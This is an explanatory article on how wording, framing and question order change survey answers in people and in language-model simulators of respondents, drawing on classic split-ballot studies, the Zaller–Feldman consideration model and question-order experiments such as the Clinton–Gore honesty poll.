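# How wording, framing and question order change the answers of people and of language models that simulate them

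## When the same question gets two answers

People answer a survey question differently depending on its wording, the terms used to frame its options, and what comes before or around it, even when its subject stays the same. Survey researchers call such a change a context effect. Researchers and companies now prompt language models to answer as particular people would, and the models' answers also change when the text of the prompt changes.

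In a well-known 1948 survey, interviewers asked one group of Americans whether the United States should let communist newspaper reporters come in and send back the news as they saw it, and 37% said yes. They first asked a second group whether a communist country like Russia should let in American reporters on the same terms, and 73% of that group then said yes to the communist reporters. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley of the survey organisation NORC reported the result in 1950. The figures appear in Stark, Silber and colleagues' *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (2018), and the wording in Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*.

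The usual explanation is that people want to be fair, so someone who has just claimed a right for American reporters finds it awkward to refuse it to communist ones. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and, as Stark and colleagues note, found a considerably smaller effect. Fewer people also wanted Russia to admit American reporters when the communist question came first. According to the survey researcher Tom W. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, that drop occurred only among people who opposed admitting communists. This breakdown is rough, because the order also changed how many people were opposed.

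Gaps as large as the one in 1948 are not typical. In the 1988 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 358 questions happened to have different neighbouring questions in different versions of the questionnaire. Smith found statistically significant differences in the answers to fourteen of them, and judged about six of those differences to be real. The true rate is probably higher, because the survey kept closely related questions together in a fixed order, and those are the questions most likely to affect one another.

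### Wording, frame, order and surroundings

The simplest context effect comes from wording alone. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe experiments in which some people were asked, "What health problems have you had in the past year?" Others heard the same question after an introduction that named the topic and said everyone in the survey was asked the question. The introduction added no content, but the people who heard it reported more health problems.

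A framing effect comes from describing the same options or facts in different terms. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, the political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that people react differently to a stranger introduced as a professor than to the same stranger introduced as a mother of four. Frames consist of words, so every framing effect is loosely also a wording effect, but the narrower term "framing effect" is useful when both descriptions fit the same thing.

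Some changes of wording also change the subject of the question, which makes it doubtful that the result should be called a "context effect". Answers often shift a lot when "Do you favour X?" is replaced with "Do you favour X or Y?" But Kalton and Schuman point out that the added alternative can raise new issues and so give respondents a different choice. Deciding whether two versions are the same question sometimes takes judgement.

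A question-order effect comes from the questions asked before the one being answered, as with the reporters. "Surroundings" is a looser term for whatever else the questionnaire contains. In one part of the American National Crime Survey, a random half of the adults answered a long series of questions about neighbourhood safety, the local police and crime news before the standard questions on whether they had been victims of crime. According to Kalton and Schuman, that half reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes than the other half. The extra questions came first, so this effect of surroundings is also a question-order effect. The example also shows that context can change answers to questions of fact, which could in principle be checked.

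### What a split ballot measures

The reporter study was a split-ballot experiment, in which researchers give different versions of a question to random halves of a sample and compare the percentages. Because the split is random, the halves should be alike in everything else, so a gap larger than sampling error must come from the version. With opinion questions, Kalton and Schuman stress, the comparison tests whether the answers are consistent. It cannot establish which version is better, and there is usually no outside record to show whether the answers are correct.

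Each respondent answered the communist question once, so the researchers observed a difference between two groups, not 36% of people changing their minds. They did not observe whether a given respondent would have said no in one order and yes in the other.

A respondent might also give different answers in two identical interviews. This response instability is common. In the panels that Zaller and Feldman cite, only about half of people gave the same answer six months later. A person who answers differently in two contexts may therefore be reacting to the context, or their answers may vary even when the context stays the same.

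### From the group to the individual

A split ballot does put limits on how many individuals would answer differently. Suppose for the moment that each person has one answer to each version. Let p1 be the share who say yes to the first version, p2 the share who say yes to the second, and a the unknown share who would say yes to both. Then p1 − a would say yes only to the first version and p2 − a only to the second. The share who would answer the two versions differently is the sum of those groups:

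s = p1 + p2 − 2a

The overlap a cannot be larger than the smaller of p1 and p2, because everyone in it is in both groups. When the overlap is as large as possible, s is at its minimum, |p1 − p2|. If p1 and p2 add up to more than 100%, the two groups of people who said yes must share at least the excess, p1 + p2 − 1; otherwise the overlap can be zero. When the overlap is as small as possible, s is at its maximum, the smaller of p1 + p2 and 2 − p1 − p2.

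For the reporters, p1 is 0.37 and p2 is 0.73, so the share of people whose answer depended on the order could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. The table shows three populations that would each have produced the published figures.

| Population | Yes in both orders | Yes only after the American question | Yes only when asked first | No in both orders | Would answer differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
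| Nobody moves against the trend | 37% | 36% | 0% | 27% | 36% |
| The two answers are statistically unrelated | 27% | 46% | 10% | 17% | 56% |
| As many as possible differ | 10% | 63% | 27% | 0% | 90% |

The last row is far-fetched, but the data don't exclude it, and a larger sample wouldn't either. More respondents would make the estimates of p1 and p2 more exact, but they would add no information about the overlap, because each person answers only one version. The same problem arises when an experiment finds no difference between the versions. If both get 50% yes, the share of people who would answer them differently could be anything from zero to 100%.

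To get a single figure, the researcher has to make an assumption, and the natural one is that nobody moves against the trend. That puts the figure at its minimum, 36%. The assumption is reasonable for the question about reporters, but not safe. A respondent who has just said that Russia can keep American reporters out has the same motive to be consistent, and so may say that communist reporters should be kept out too, when they might have let them in if asked about them first.

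Smith found hints of such opposite movement elsewhere. In one experiment, some people answered questions about government spending before a question on taxes, and others answered the tax question first. The order changed how many called their taxes too high. Among those most opposed to spending, the difference ran the opposite way from everyone else's, with 58% calling taxes too high in one order and 65% in the other. Smith concluded that the total movement among individuals was substantially greater than the net movement of the group, but the evidence that it was substantially greater is thin. The reversal rests on about 90 people in each order, so the seven-point gap is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Even if the percentages are taken at face value, analyzing Smith's four spending groups separately raises the minimum share of people affected only from about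 13% to about 15%. The true share may be much higher, but these figures are not enough to show that.

### Asking the same person twice

The direct remedy is a repeated-measures design, in which the same people answer both versions of a question, so the researcher can count the overlap instead of guessing at it. A related form asks for people's opinions before and after they receive information or an argument. Survey experimenters long worried that the first answer would bias the second. An influential 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, cited in Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler's *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (2025), found that asking beforehand did not bias the estimated effects and made them much more precise. Jordan and colleagues then varied the design of six classic political science experiments, with 13,163 American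 adults in three samples, and favoured repeated measures for most purposes.

The word "most" in their title matters here because, when a study tests the effect of earlier questions, the first interview can itself affect answers in the second. Someone who has already answered the question about communist reporters can't hear it as new, and may repeat the first answer just to be consistent. Waiting a few weeks between interviews weakens the memory of the first, but it also gives opinions time to change for other reasons.

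Some people would also change their answers if the question stayed the same. Suppose 30% of people answer two versions of a question differently, and 25% of a comparable group answer differently when they get the identical version twice. This ordinary instability could then explain most of the 30%. A count of people who switch is hard to interpret without that second figure, so a study that aims to measure context effects in individuals should include a group that gets the same question twice.

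### What a simulator is

A simulator is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular person or kind of person would. Researchers often call a simulator of one individual a digital twin. The persona prompt is the text that specifies whom to simulate. It may be a few demographic facts (a 52-year-old female nurse from Ohio), a summary of the person's views, an interview, or a long record of past answers.

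*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) prints an example prompt, which opens with a profile of the respondent or the respondent's earlier survey answers. It then asks the model to answer new questions as that person would in a survey, and to return the answers in a fixed computer-readable format. All the new questions go into this one prompt after the persona, so the model's input includes the earlier questions when it answers the later ones. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) notes that in a human survey the interface controls the order of the questions and the permitted answers, whereas a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). A change to the persona, the question or the formatting instructions can therefore alter the answer.

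The model produces its answer one token at a time, at each step assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after the question about communist reporters it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. The software can always take the most likely token, which yields "yes" on every run as long as the probabilities stay the same. Or it can sample, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, which yields "no" in about three runs out of ten. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T the software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.7 and 0.3 into roughly 0.84 and 0.16. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The software samples that text too, so two runs can reach different answers through different reasoning.

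A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 because the real person would say yes seven times out of ten, or equally because the person always says yes but the prompt includes too little detail to make that clear.

Simulators are appealing mostly for practical reasons. Surveys are slow and expensive, and people tire of them, while a simulator can be run on another questionnaire at any time. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes how firms doing market research hope to turn the years of customer records and repeat surveys they already hold into detailed models of individual customers. To test this idea, the study built simulators of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey and scored them on 183 questions whose answers were withheld from the models. With the fullest records, simulators given a person's raw past answers were more accurate than those given a written summary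 of the person, whichever model the study used.

Other projects try to predict what a person would do or want in a new situation. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses Twin-2K-500, a public data set with 500 questions about each of more than two thousand people and 88 more held back for testing. The study predicts how individuals will respond in a pricing task, including for people and products not used to build the system.

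The main limitation of a split ballot is that each respondent sees only one version of a question. Simulators also make it possible to ask the same simulated person both versions in separate runs, with nothing carried over between them, and count how often the answers differ. Repeating the same prompt gives a baseline, because any disagreement between those runs comes from the system's randomness.

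Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's answers, beyond that randomness, when the text of the prompt changes. Some of this change may be accurate, since people's answers shift too. A simulator of the American public of 1948 that returned 37% yes in both question orders would be wrong, because the public's answers changed with the order. Excess brittleness is the part of prompt sensitivity that doesn't match any change in the people simulated, so measuring it requires knowing how much their own answers would have changed.

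## How a person composes an answer

A simulator's answers should change with the context about as much as people's do, so it matters why people's answers change. Most explanations start from the idea that people often give a constructed answer, which they put together when asked, using whatever comes to mind, rather than recalling an opinion already stored in memory.

### Four steps from question to answer

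Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering a question into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, uses them to form a judgment, and maps that judgment onto one of the available answers. Earlier questions can interfere with every step.

To interpret a question, a respondent has to work out what issue it concerns. That is hard when the issue is obscure, as with the Monetary Control Bill, a bill before the US Congress. When Tourangeau and Rasinski put a block of inflation questions directly before a question on the bill, 27.5% of respondents favoured it, against 12.5% after neutral questions. Some people apparently took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. Support did not rise when they scattered the same inflation questions through the questionnaire. In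 a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the wording made the issue clear.

People in an interview rarely search their memories thoroughly, because they have little time or motive to do so. They recall a sample of their beliefs, tilted towards whatever comes to mind most easily. In another of the experiments, respondents who had answered four questions on women's rights supported legal abortion more than those who had answered four on traditional values, and a group given neutral questions fell in between. The women's-rights questions probably brought to mind the idea that abortion is a woman's own choice. Respondents are unlikely to have misinterpreted the abortion question, because the issue is familiar and the researchers had scattered the earlier questions.

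In the judgment step, people need a way to weigh their beliefs and often a standard of comparison. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe an experiment by Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger in which people recalled good or bad events and then rated their present lives. Those who recalled good events rated themselves less happy, presumably because the present compared badly. The question about American reporters also affects judgment, by giving people a rule of even-handedness to apply to the question about communist reporters.

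Finally, the respondent picks an option and may edit the answer before giving it. Some people do this to be consistent with their earlier answers, and others to look moderate. For example, someone with mildly pro-choice views who has just given several pro-choice answers may give a pro-life one so that the interviewer doesn't take them for an activist.

These examples suggest that an earlier question can pull an answer towards itself or push it away. Recalling happy memories could also have either effect, and it raised people's ratings of their present lives when they recalled the memories vividly and in detail. Tourangeau and Rasinski list conditions that favour each direction, but concede that nobody has identified all of them. Because their scheme includes so many ways for an answer to shift, it can explain almost any result afterwards. It is more useful where it makes a narrower prediction,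 such as that earlier questions will most easily change the answers of people with beliefs on both sides of an issue.

### Vague minds or vague questions

Political scientists were at first more troubled by people giving different answers to the same question. In January and June 1980, the National Election Studies, an American academic survey programme, asked the same people whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia or whether that would be a big mistake. Zaller and Feldman grouped the answers, given on a seven-point scale, as follows. Each cell is a percentage of all respondents.

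| Answer in January | Cooperate in June | Middle in June | Tougher in June | Unsure in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 25% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| Middle | 8% | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| Tougher | 8% | 5% | 17% | 3% |
| Unsure | 2% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The diagonal shows the people who gave the same answer twice, 50% in total. For a question on government services the figure was 49%, and Zaller and Feldman put the usual range at 45% to 55%. If people's answers in January and June were unrelated, about 30% would still have matched by chance. Cooperation was the choice of 41% in January and 43% in June, so about 18% would have chosen it both times, and matches on the other three answers make up the rest.

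Most of the change involved people who were in the middle or unsure in at least one interview. Only 13% switched from cooperation to toughness or the reverse, and only 10% switched sides on government services.

Philip Converse offered an explanation for such figures in 1964, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. He argued that many people have no meaningful opinion on an issue, only a "non-attitude", but politely choose an answer anyway, more or less at random. In its pure form, the theory divides people into those with fixed opinions and those who guess. Converse meant the pure form only for very abstract issues and later wrote of opinions as more or less "crystallized". But as Zaller and Feldman complain, nobody had found a way to measure crystallization apart from the stability it was supposed to explain.

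Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that people have stable opinions but answer inconsistently because the questions and answer categories are vague. He treated a measured answer as a true attitude plus a random error. When he estimated the error and applied the estimates to Converse's evidence, he found that nearly all the inconsistency came from the questions. This mattered because if voters have no opinions then, in Achen's words, "Democratic theory loses its starting point." But the error was very large, half or more of the variation in typical survey answers, and Zaller and Feldman object that calling it "measurement error" does little to explain where it comes from.

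### Drawing from a mixed pool

Zaller and Feldman proposed instead that people have real reactions to an issue but no single position on it. The basic unit of their model is the consideration, a reason that comes to mind for favouring one side. Someone answering a question about defence spending might think of Pentagon waste, and that consideration may well decide the answer.

The model has three axioms. The ambivalence axiom is that most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. The response axiom is that people answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. The accessibility axiom is that chance partly determines which considerations those are, but people are somewhat more likely to draw on ones they have thought about recently. A person who rarely thinks about the issue may have only one consideration in mind and will base the answer on it alone.

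A small example shows how this works. Suppose 60% of a person's considerations favour a policy. The person draws n of them at random, each draw independent of the others, and answers with the majority. With n = 1 the chance of a yes is 0.60. Test-retest agreement, the chance that the same person gives the same answer on a second asking, is 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52. With n = 5 a yes needs at least three favourable draws:

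P(yes) = 10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

Agreement is then about 0.57, so even a person who calls up five considerations and has a definite leaning changes their answer 43% of the time, although the question and the person's beliefs stay the same.

If an earlier question makes each favourable consideration twice as likely to come up, the favourable share of what the person draws from rises from 60% to 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4) = 75%, and with n = 5 the chance of a yes rises to 0.90. In a population of such people, support would be 21 points higher after the earlier question. The earlier question causes this context effect by tilting the same random draw that makes a person's answers unstable.

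A researcher can still miss this effect when checking whether more people switch answers than ordinary instability would produce. If this person answers once in each context, the two answers differ 36% of the time, which is less often than when they answer the same question twice without the earlier question. The context effect is that most of the changes go the same way, and counting the changes doesn't reveal that.

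How far people move depends on their mix of considerations. Here is the same calculation for four people, each drawing five:

| Share of considerations in favour | Chance of yes | Chance of yes after the earlier question | Same answer twice without the earlier question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 63% | 57% |
| 60% | 68% | 90% | 57% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99% | 98% |

Earlier questions most affect the people whose answers vary most at random. Zaller and Feldman cite an experiment by Tourangeau and colleagues that fits this pattern. Earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important, but did not shift other people's answers.

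In this example, more thought often strengthens the effect of context. When the person at 40% draws five considerations, context raises their chance of saying yes from 32% to 63%. With 25 draws, the chance rises from 15% to 77%, because a larger sample matches the tilted pool more closely. Tourangeau and Rasinski expected something similar in real people, because if earlier questions have biased the search, thinking longer may just turn up more considerations of the same kind, at least until the person has gone through everything they believe.

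The arithmetic cannot show that people answer like this. Someone who firmly favours the policy, but misunderstands the question 32% of the time and then says no, would say yes with probability 0.68 and give the same answer twice 57% of the time, like the person with mixed considerations. Repeating the question any number of times would not tell the two apart, so a researcher has to find out what people were thinking.

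### Asking people what was on their minds

Zaller and Feldman tried this in a 1987 pilot study for the National Election Studies. Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May and reached 360 of them again in June. They asked whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, how much it should spend on services, and whether it should make special efforts to help black Americans. A random half of the respondents answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds while answering, a method called retrospective probing. The other half got "stop-and-think" probes, which asked what came to mind about each side of the issue before they answered. Coders then marked which side, if any, each remark favoured.

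Zaller and Feldman (1987) reported in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* that even the least informed respondents generally made one or two substantive remarks per issue. The researchers had not been sure that people would have much to say. The finding counts against the idea that most unstable answers are guesses by people with nothing in mind, though an interviewer's probing may draw out remarks on things people don't much care about.

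Many people were also ambivalent. The study counted a person as ambivalent on an issue if, over the two interviews, they made remarks on opposing sides, said they were torn, or acknowledged both sides in a single comment. By this standard, 36% to 48% were ambivalent with the retrospective probes, depending on the issue, and roughly 75% with the stop-and-think probes. The retrospective figures are probably too low, because people were explaining an answer they had just given and had no reason to list everything they believed. The 75% may be too high, because asking about each side in turn invites a remark on each.

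People's remarks matched their answers fairly well. The correlation between the balance of remarks and the answer averaged about 0.4 when people made the remarks before answering, and ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 when they made them afterwards. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to coding errors, which were more common for remarks made before answering. Another likely reason is that people who have just given an answer look for reasons to justify it. The 0.4 is therefore the safer estimate of how strongly considerations shape answers, although coding errors probably make it too low.

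In the most vivid case, a teacher interviewed in May wanted more government services and spending because the country faced an educational crisis and schools badly needed money. A month later, the teacher did not mention education and wanted cuts because government had grown too big. The teacher did not seem torn in either interview. Another respondent raised much the same conflicting considerations both times, but went from the conservative answer to the liberal one. It seems a person can change their answer either because different considerations come to mind or because the same ones are closely balanced.

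### Where the model did badly

If the model is right, people whose considerations all point one way should give stable answers, and people whose considerations are evenly split should be at 50%. Zaller and Feldman scored each person's consistency as

|liberal remarks − conservative remarks| / (liberal + conservative + ambivalent remarks)

using both interviews together. With the retrospective probes, people who scored zero gave the same answer twice 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the issue, and people who scored one did so 87% to 96% of the time. With the stop-and-think probes the relationship was weaker. On government services, fully consistent people repeated their answer only 73% of the time, when the model implies 100%. Zaller and Feldman blamed coding errors again and showed that the relationship was weakest for the questions whose remarks were hardest to code.

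This test has a more basic problem. A person who gives opposite answers in May and June, and explains each one, will mention opposite reasons, whatever caused the change. Part of the relationship between consistency and stability therefore comes from the test itself. A cleaner test would use the remarks from a single interview to predict whether a person changes their answer between the two interviews. Zaller and Feldman tried this, and the remarks had almost no predictive power.

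That result is a serious problem for the model. If people draw considerations independently from a pool, someone who voices both sides in one interview probably has a mixed pool and should be more likely to switch later. Zaller and Feldman suggest that once the teacher had begun to see the question as one about schools, or about bloated government, that view kept the other from coming to mind. This is plausible, but it changes the model, because considerations would then come to mind in clusters, and five remarks on one theme would be closer to one draw than to five. Much of the randomness would also lie in how people interpret the question rather than in which considerations they retrieve. In the 1987 report, Zaller and Feldman had leaned towards a version like this, in which a single dominant consideration decides the answer and people are in effect answering different questions on different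 occasions.

The prediction that the stop-and-think probes would make people's answers steadier, by making them draw on more considerations, also failed. Among the less politically aware, the correlation between the May and June answers was lower with these probes than with the retrospective ones (0.45 against 0.68 on job guarantees, for example). Among the more aware there was no clear difference. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the retrospective version explicitly let people decline the question. In that version 38% of the less aware gave no opinion, against 4% in the stop-and-think version, so those who did answer were a more selected group. Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which asking people for their reasons made their reported attitudes less reliable, perhaps because people then listed arguments and neglected their feelings.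 One result was in the expected direction, as the answers of the more aware followed general ideology about twice as closely after they stopped to think.

### Stored evaluations and averaged answers

People may compose much of their answer before the interview. Hastie and Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, distinguish between judgments that people make from memory and those they make "on-line", as information arrives. Someone following an election might adjust their opinion of a candidate slightly after each news story, then remember the opinion but forget the stories. When asked, they report that opinion, which may have little to do with the thoughts that come to mind at that moment.

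Zaller and Feldman accept that people sometimes keep a running evaluation and report it when asked, but reply that researchers had found evidence of this only for judgments of people, not for opinions on policy. Policy questions are numerous and often obscure, and few citizens keep a running evaluation of each. The four-step scheme allows for both kinds of answer, since a respondent can retrieve a stored evaluation instead of separate beliefs. A stored evaluation would presumably be harder to shift, but an earlier question could still change how the person understands the current one or edits the answer.

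A stronger challenge came from Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*. They averaged each person's answers to many questions in a broad area, such as government involvement in the economy. The averages were much more stable over time than answers to single questions, and with enough questions could approach the stability of party identification. They concluded that people have stable preferences, which measurement error in single questions had hidden.

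But averaging reduces random variation whatever its source. If each answer contains an independent random part with variance v, the average of k answers contains one with variance v/k. Suppose the person with 60% favourable considerations answers 25 similar questions, drawing five considerations for each. They will say yes to about 17, usually within two or three of that, and do much the same a year later. The total is stable even though any one answer could easily have been different. So the result of Ansolabehere and colleagues shows that people have lasting leanings in broad areas, but Zaller and Feldman also expected stable leanings beneath the changing answers. The result doesn't settle whether such a leaning is the person's real preference.

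Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tried to separate the two explanations. If vague questions are the problem, averaging answers across several questions should reveal stable opinions in nearly everyone. They grouped people in American and British panels by whether, in both interviews, they correctly placed the parties or candidates relative to each other on an issue. Across six sets of four economic questions, the averaged scores of people who got every placement right correlated at 0.82 from one interview to the next, compared with 0.34 for people who got none right. Averaging over more questions did little to make scores more stable among people who lacked this knowledge.

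Earlier studies compared people by general political knowledge and often found only modest differences. In the 1972–76 American panel, for instance, the correlation was 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 in the most knowledgeable. Sorting the same people by how well they could place the parties gave 0.36 and 0.88. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues. On some issues, including abortion and the busing of children to desegregate schools, even people who couldn't place the parties had moderately stable opinions.

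These comparisons are evidence against the idea that vague questions account for most of the instability. Answers to the same questions were much more stable for some people than for others, and individuals gave more stable answers on issues where they knew the parties' positions. That knowledge may not be the cause, since people who care about an issue may learn the parties' positions because they care, as Freeder and colleagues acknowledge.

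Another piece of their evidence is weaker. They found that people who knew the positions had stable views mainly when they agreed with their own party in the first interview, and concluded that better understanding of the question could not explain the stability. But someone who agrees with their party and misreads the question in the first interview will be counted as disagreeing, and will seem to change their mind when they read it correctly the next time. Measurement error alone could therefore produce some of the difference in stability between the two groups.

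Researchers still disagree about how stable people's political preferences are. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* used panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and a statistical method for separating preferences from the way questions measure them. It reports surprisingly stable preferences at all levels of political sophistication. Freeder and colleagues would answer that general sophistication is too coarse a measure to show whose preferences are unstable.

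A more direct approach is to improve the questions and see whether people's answers become more stable. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, a paper from Harvard, revisits whether non-attitudes or measurement error explains the changes. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, better surveys did not bring the rate of changed answers below 23%, and neither explanation was well supported. The rate is close to that of a 1948 panel study in Elmira, where around 22% of people changed their reported vote choice within a month. If three-quarters of a century of better survey practice has not lowered the rate, poor wording is unlikely to be the main cause. Converse's guessers would still change their answers, but so would people with real and conflicting considerations.

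## How earlier questions change later answers

An earlier question can change a later answer by bringing something to mind, by committing the respondent to a principle, or by changing what the later question seems to mean. In dozens of polls that asked two questions in both orders, the order changed how people answered each question but, unexpectedly, hardly changed the total number of people who said yes to one and no to the other.

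### Reminders and even-handedness

The simplest explanation is priming, in which one question brings to mind a consideration that influences the next answer. In a December 2008 poll cited in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country. Among those who had just answered a question about President George W. Bush's performance, 88% said so. The question about Bush presumably led people to judge the country partly by his record.

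The norm of even-handedness behind the reporter effect depends less on what is fresh in the mind, because people need only remember that they claimed a right for one side. Howard Schuman, Graham Kalton and Jacob Ludwig found in 1983 that the effect survived when more than a dozen other questions separated the two reporter questions. Tourangeau and Rasinski's inflation questions, however, had no effect when they were scattered among other questions.

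People who try to be even-handed should give more similar answers to two parallel questions. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, asked 224 people whether they favoured affirmative action for women and for racial minorities. Support for the programmes for minorities was 53% when that question came first and 59% when it came second. Support for the programmes for women was 70% when that question came first and 64% when it came second. The sample was small enough that these shifts could be due to chance, but an earlier national survey had found the same pattern.

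Answers can also converge when fairness is hardly involved. *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2016) describes an experiment in which 131 students rated how effective public service announcements were for themselves and for their friends, on a nine-point scale. Students who rated the effect on themselves first averaged 4.64 for themselves and 4.14 for their friends. Those who rated the effect on their friends first averaged 3.88 for their friends and 4.11 for themselves. In both orders the second rating stayed close to the first, as if students had adjusted the number they had just given.

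However, an earlier question does not always change the answers to a related one. In *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) asked 874 members of a German online panel two questions on political solidarity, one about Germany and one about Europe, and found no effect of order.

### Dating and life satisfaction

*Priming and Communication* (1988), by Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz, reports the best-known experiment on priming by an earlier question. The researchers asked students how happy they were with life in general and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.12) when the general question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Students who had just thought about their dating apparently used it to judge their whole lives.

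The same researchers also found that the correlation fell sharply when they introduced the two questions together, as questions about two areas of life. They explain this by a rule of ordinary conversation, that someone who asks a second question normally wants new information. If a friend asks how your marriage is and then how life is, you will probably talk about work or your health, because you have already covered the marriage. People can therefore take a general question to mean "apart from what you have just told me", especially when the two questions clearly belong together.

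Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai repeated the experiment in 1991 with questions about marriage. The correlation between marital and general satisfaction was 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first. It was 0.18 when the marriage question came first and a joint introduction covered both questions.

Later work casts doubt on an effect anywhere near this large. The difference between 0.32 and 0.67 came from about fifty people in each order, too few to estimate its size precisely. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled the available studies in 2005 and concluded that the order of such questions usually matters little. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories, ran a version of the marriage study with several thousand people. The correlation was slightly lower when the relationship question came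 first, the opposite of the original result.

The failure could have occurred because people who saw the two questions side by side left the relationship out of their general answer, as they might in conversation. But this explanation allows the correlation to rise or fall, so it has to include a way to predict which will happen. The joint introduction was meant to provide one, and the original experiments without it did find large increases. Overall, the evidence suggests that a preceding question can change what people count as part of their life satisfaction, but usually changes their answers only a little.

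Conversational rules may better explain some opinion poll results. In a 1979 survey by Schuman and Presser, about 61% of Americans supported legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children. Support was about 48% when the question followed one about abortion when a birth defect was likely, which most people favoured. There are two possible explanations for the difference, and the percentages alone can't distinguish them. Some respondents may have taken the later question to exclude birth defects. Others may have understood it the same way regardless of order, but found not wanting another child a weaker reason after considering a more serious one.

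### Why a reminder can push either way

Assimilation occurs when an answer moves towards whatever the earlier question brought to mind, and contrast when it moves away. Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed the inclusion/exclusion model to explain when each occurs. They argue that people judge something by forming a temporary picture of it and a temporary standard to compare it with. Information that people include in the picture causes assimilation, while information they leave out can cause contrast, either because the picture now lacks it or because they use it as the standard.

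In one experiment, Germans who had first thought about politicians involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less but trusted specific other politicians more. The disgraced politicians belong to the group "politicians", so people include them when they judge the group. A judgment of another individual cannot include them, so people use them as a standard of comparison, which makes that individual seem more trustworthy.

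The model thus predicts that the same reminder can have opposite effects, depending on how broad the later question is. Purely automatic priming would not predict this. The model is less useful when a person could reasonably either include the information or leave it out. Researchers then need another cue to make a prediction, such as a joint introduction that makes repetition seem unwelcome. Without one, they can explain either result afterwards by saying that people included the information if there was assimilation and excluded it if there was contrast.

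Asking about one politician first can change how people rate another from the same party. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. 50% said Clinton was honest and trustworthy when his question came first, and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the figure fell from 68% when his question came first to 60% when it came second. Gore's lead was 18 points when comparing answers to the first question each group heard, but only 3 points when comparing answers to the second.

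David Moore of Gallup used this poll in 2002 as one of four examples in a classification of order effects. He compared the answers to each question when it was asked first, and respondents had nothing to compare it with, to the answers when it was asked second. The figures below, from Wang and Busemeyer's 2013 paper, leave out people who gave no opinion, so the Clinton and Gore figures are a little higher than those above.

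| Moore's term | Question | Yes when first | Yes when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Clinton is honest | 53% | 59% |
| | Gore is honest | 76% | 67% |
| Contrast | Newt Gingrich is honest | 48% | 41% |
| | Bob Dole is honest | 69% | 71% |
| Additive | Many or almost all whites dislike blacks | 42% | 54% |
| | Many or almost all blacks dislike whites | 46% | 56% |
| Subtractive | Pete Rose should be eligible for the Hall of Fame | 66% | 54% |
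| | Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame | 48% | 36% |

Gingrich and Dole were the Republican leaders in Congress, and Rose and Jackson were baseball players barred over gambling and game-fixing. The classification describes the results but doesn't explain why Clinton's and Gore's ratings converged while Gingrich's and Dole's moved apart, even though each pair were close political allies. Perhaps people saw Clinton and Gore as a team and compared Gingrich with Dole as rivals, but no one could have been sure of that from the questions alone. Dole's rise is also within sampling error, so the evidence for the contrast pattern comes mainly from the fall in Gingrich's rating.

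### Where the answers disagree equally often

The pairs of answers in the Clinton–Gore poll show something that the separate percentages don't. This table gives them for each question order, again excluding people who had no opinion.

| Pair of answers | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton honest | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore honest | 17.7% | 19.9% |
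| Neither honest | 28.9% | 21.3% |

The middle two rows contain the people who said yes about one man and no about the other. Their share is 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. This is an instance of the QQ equality (short for "quantum question"), which holds when the chance that the two answers differ is the same in both orders. Ordinary probability theory doesn't require it, since different people answered in each order and the order clearly affected their answers.

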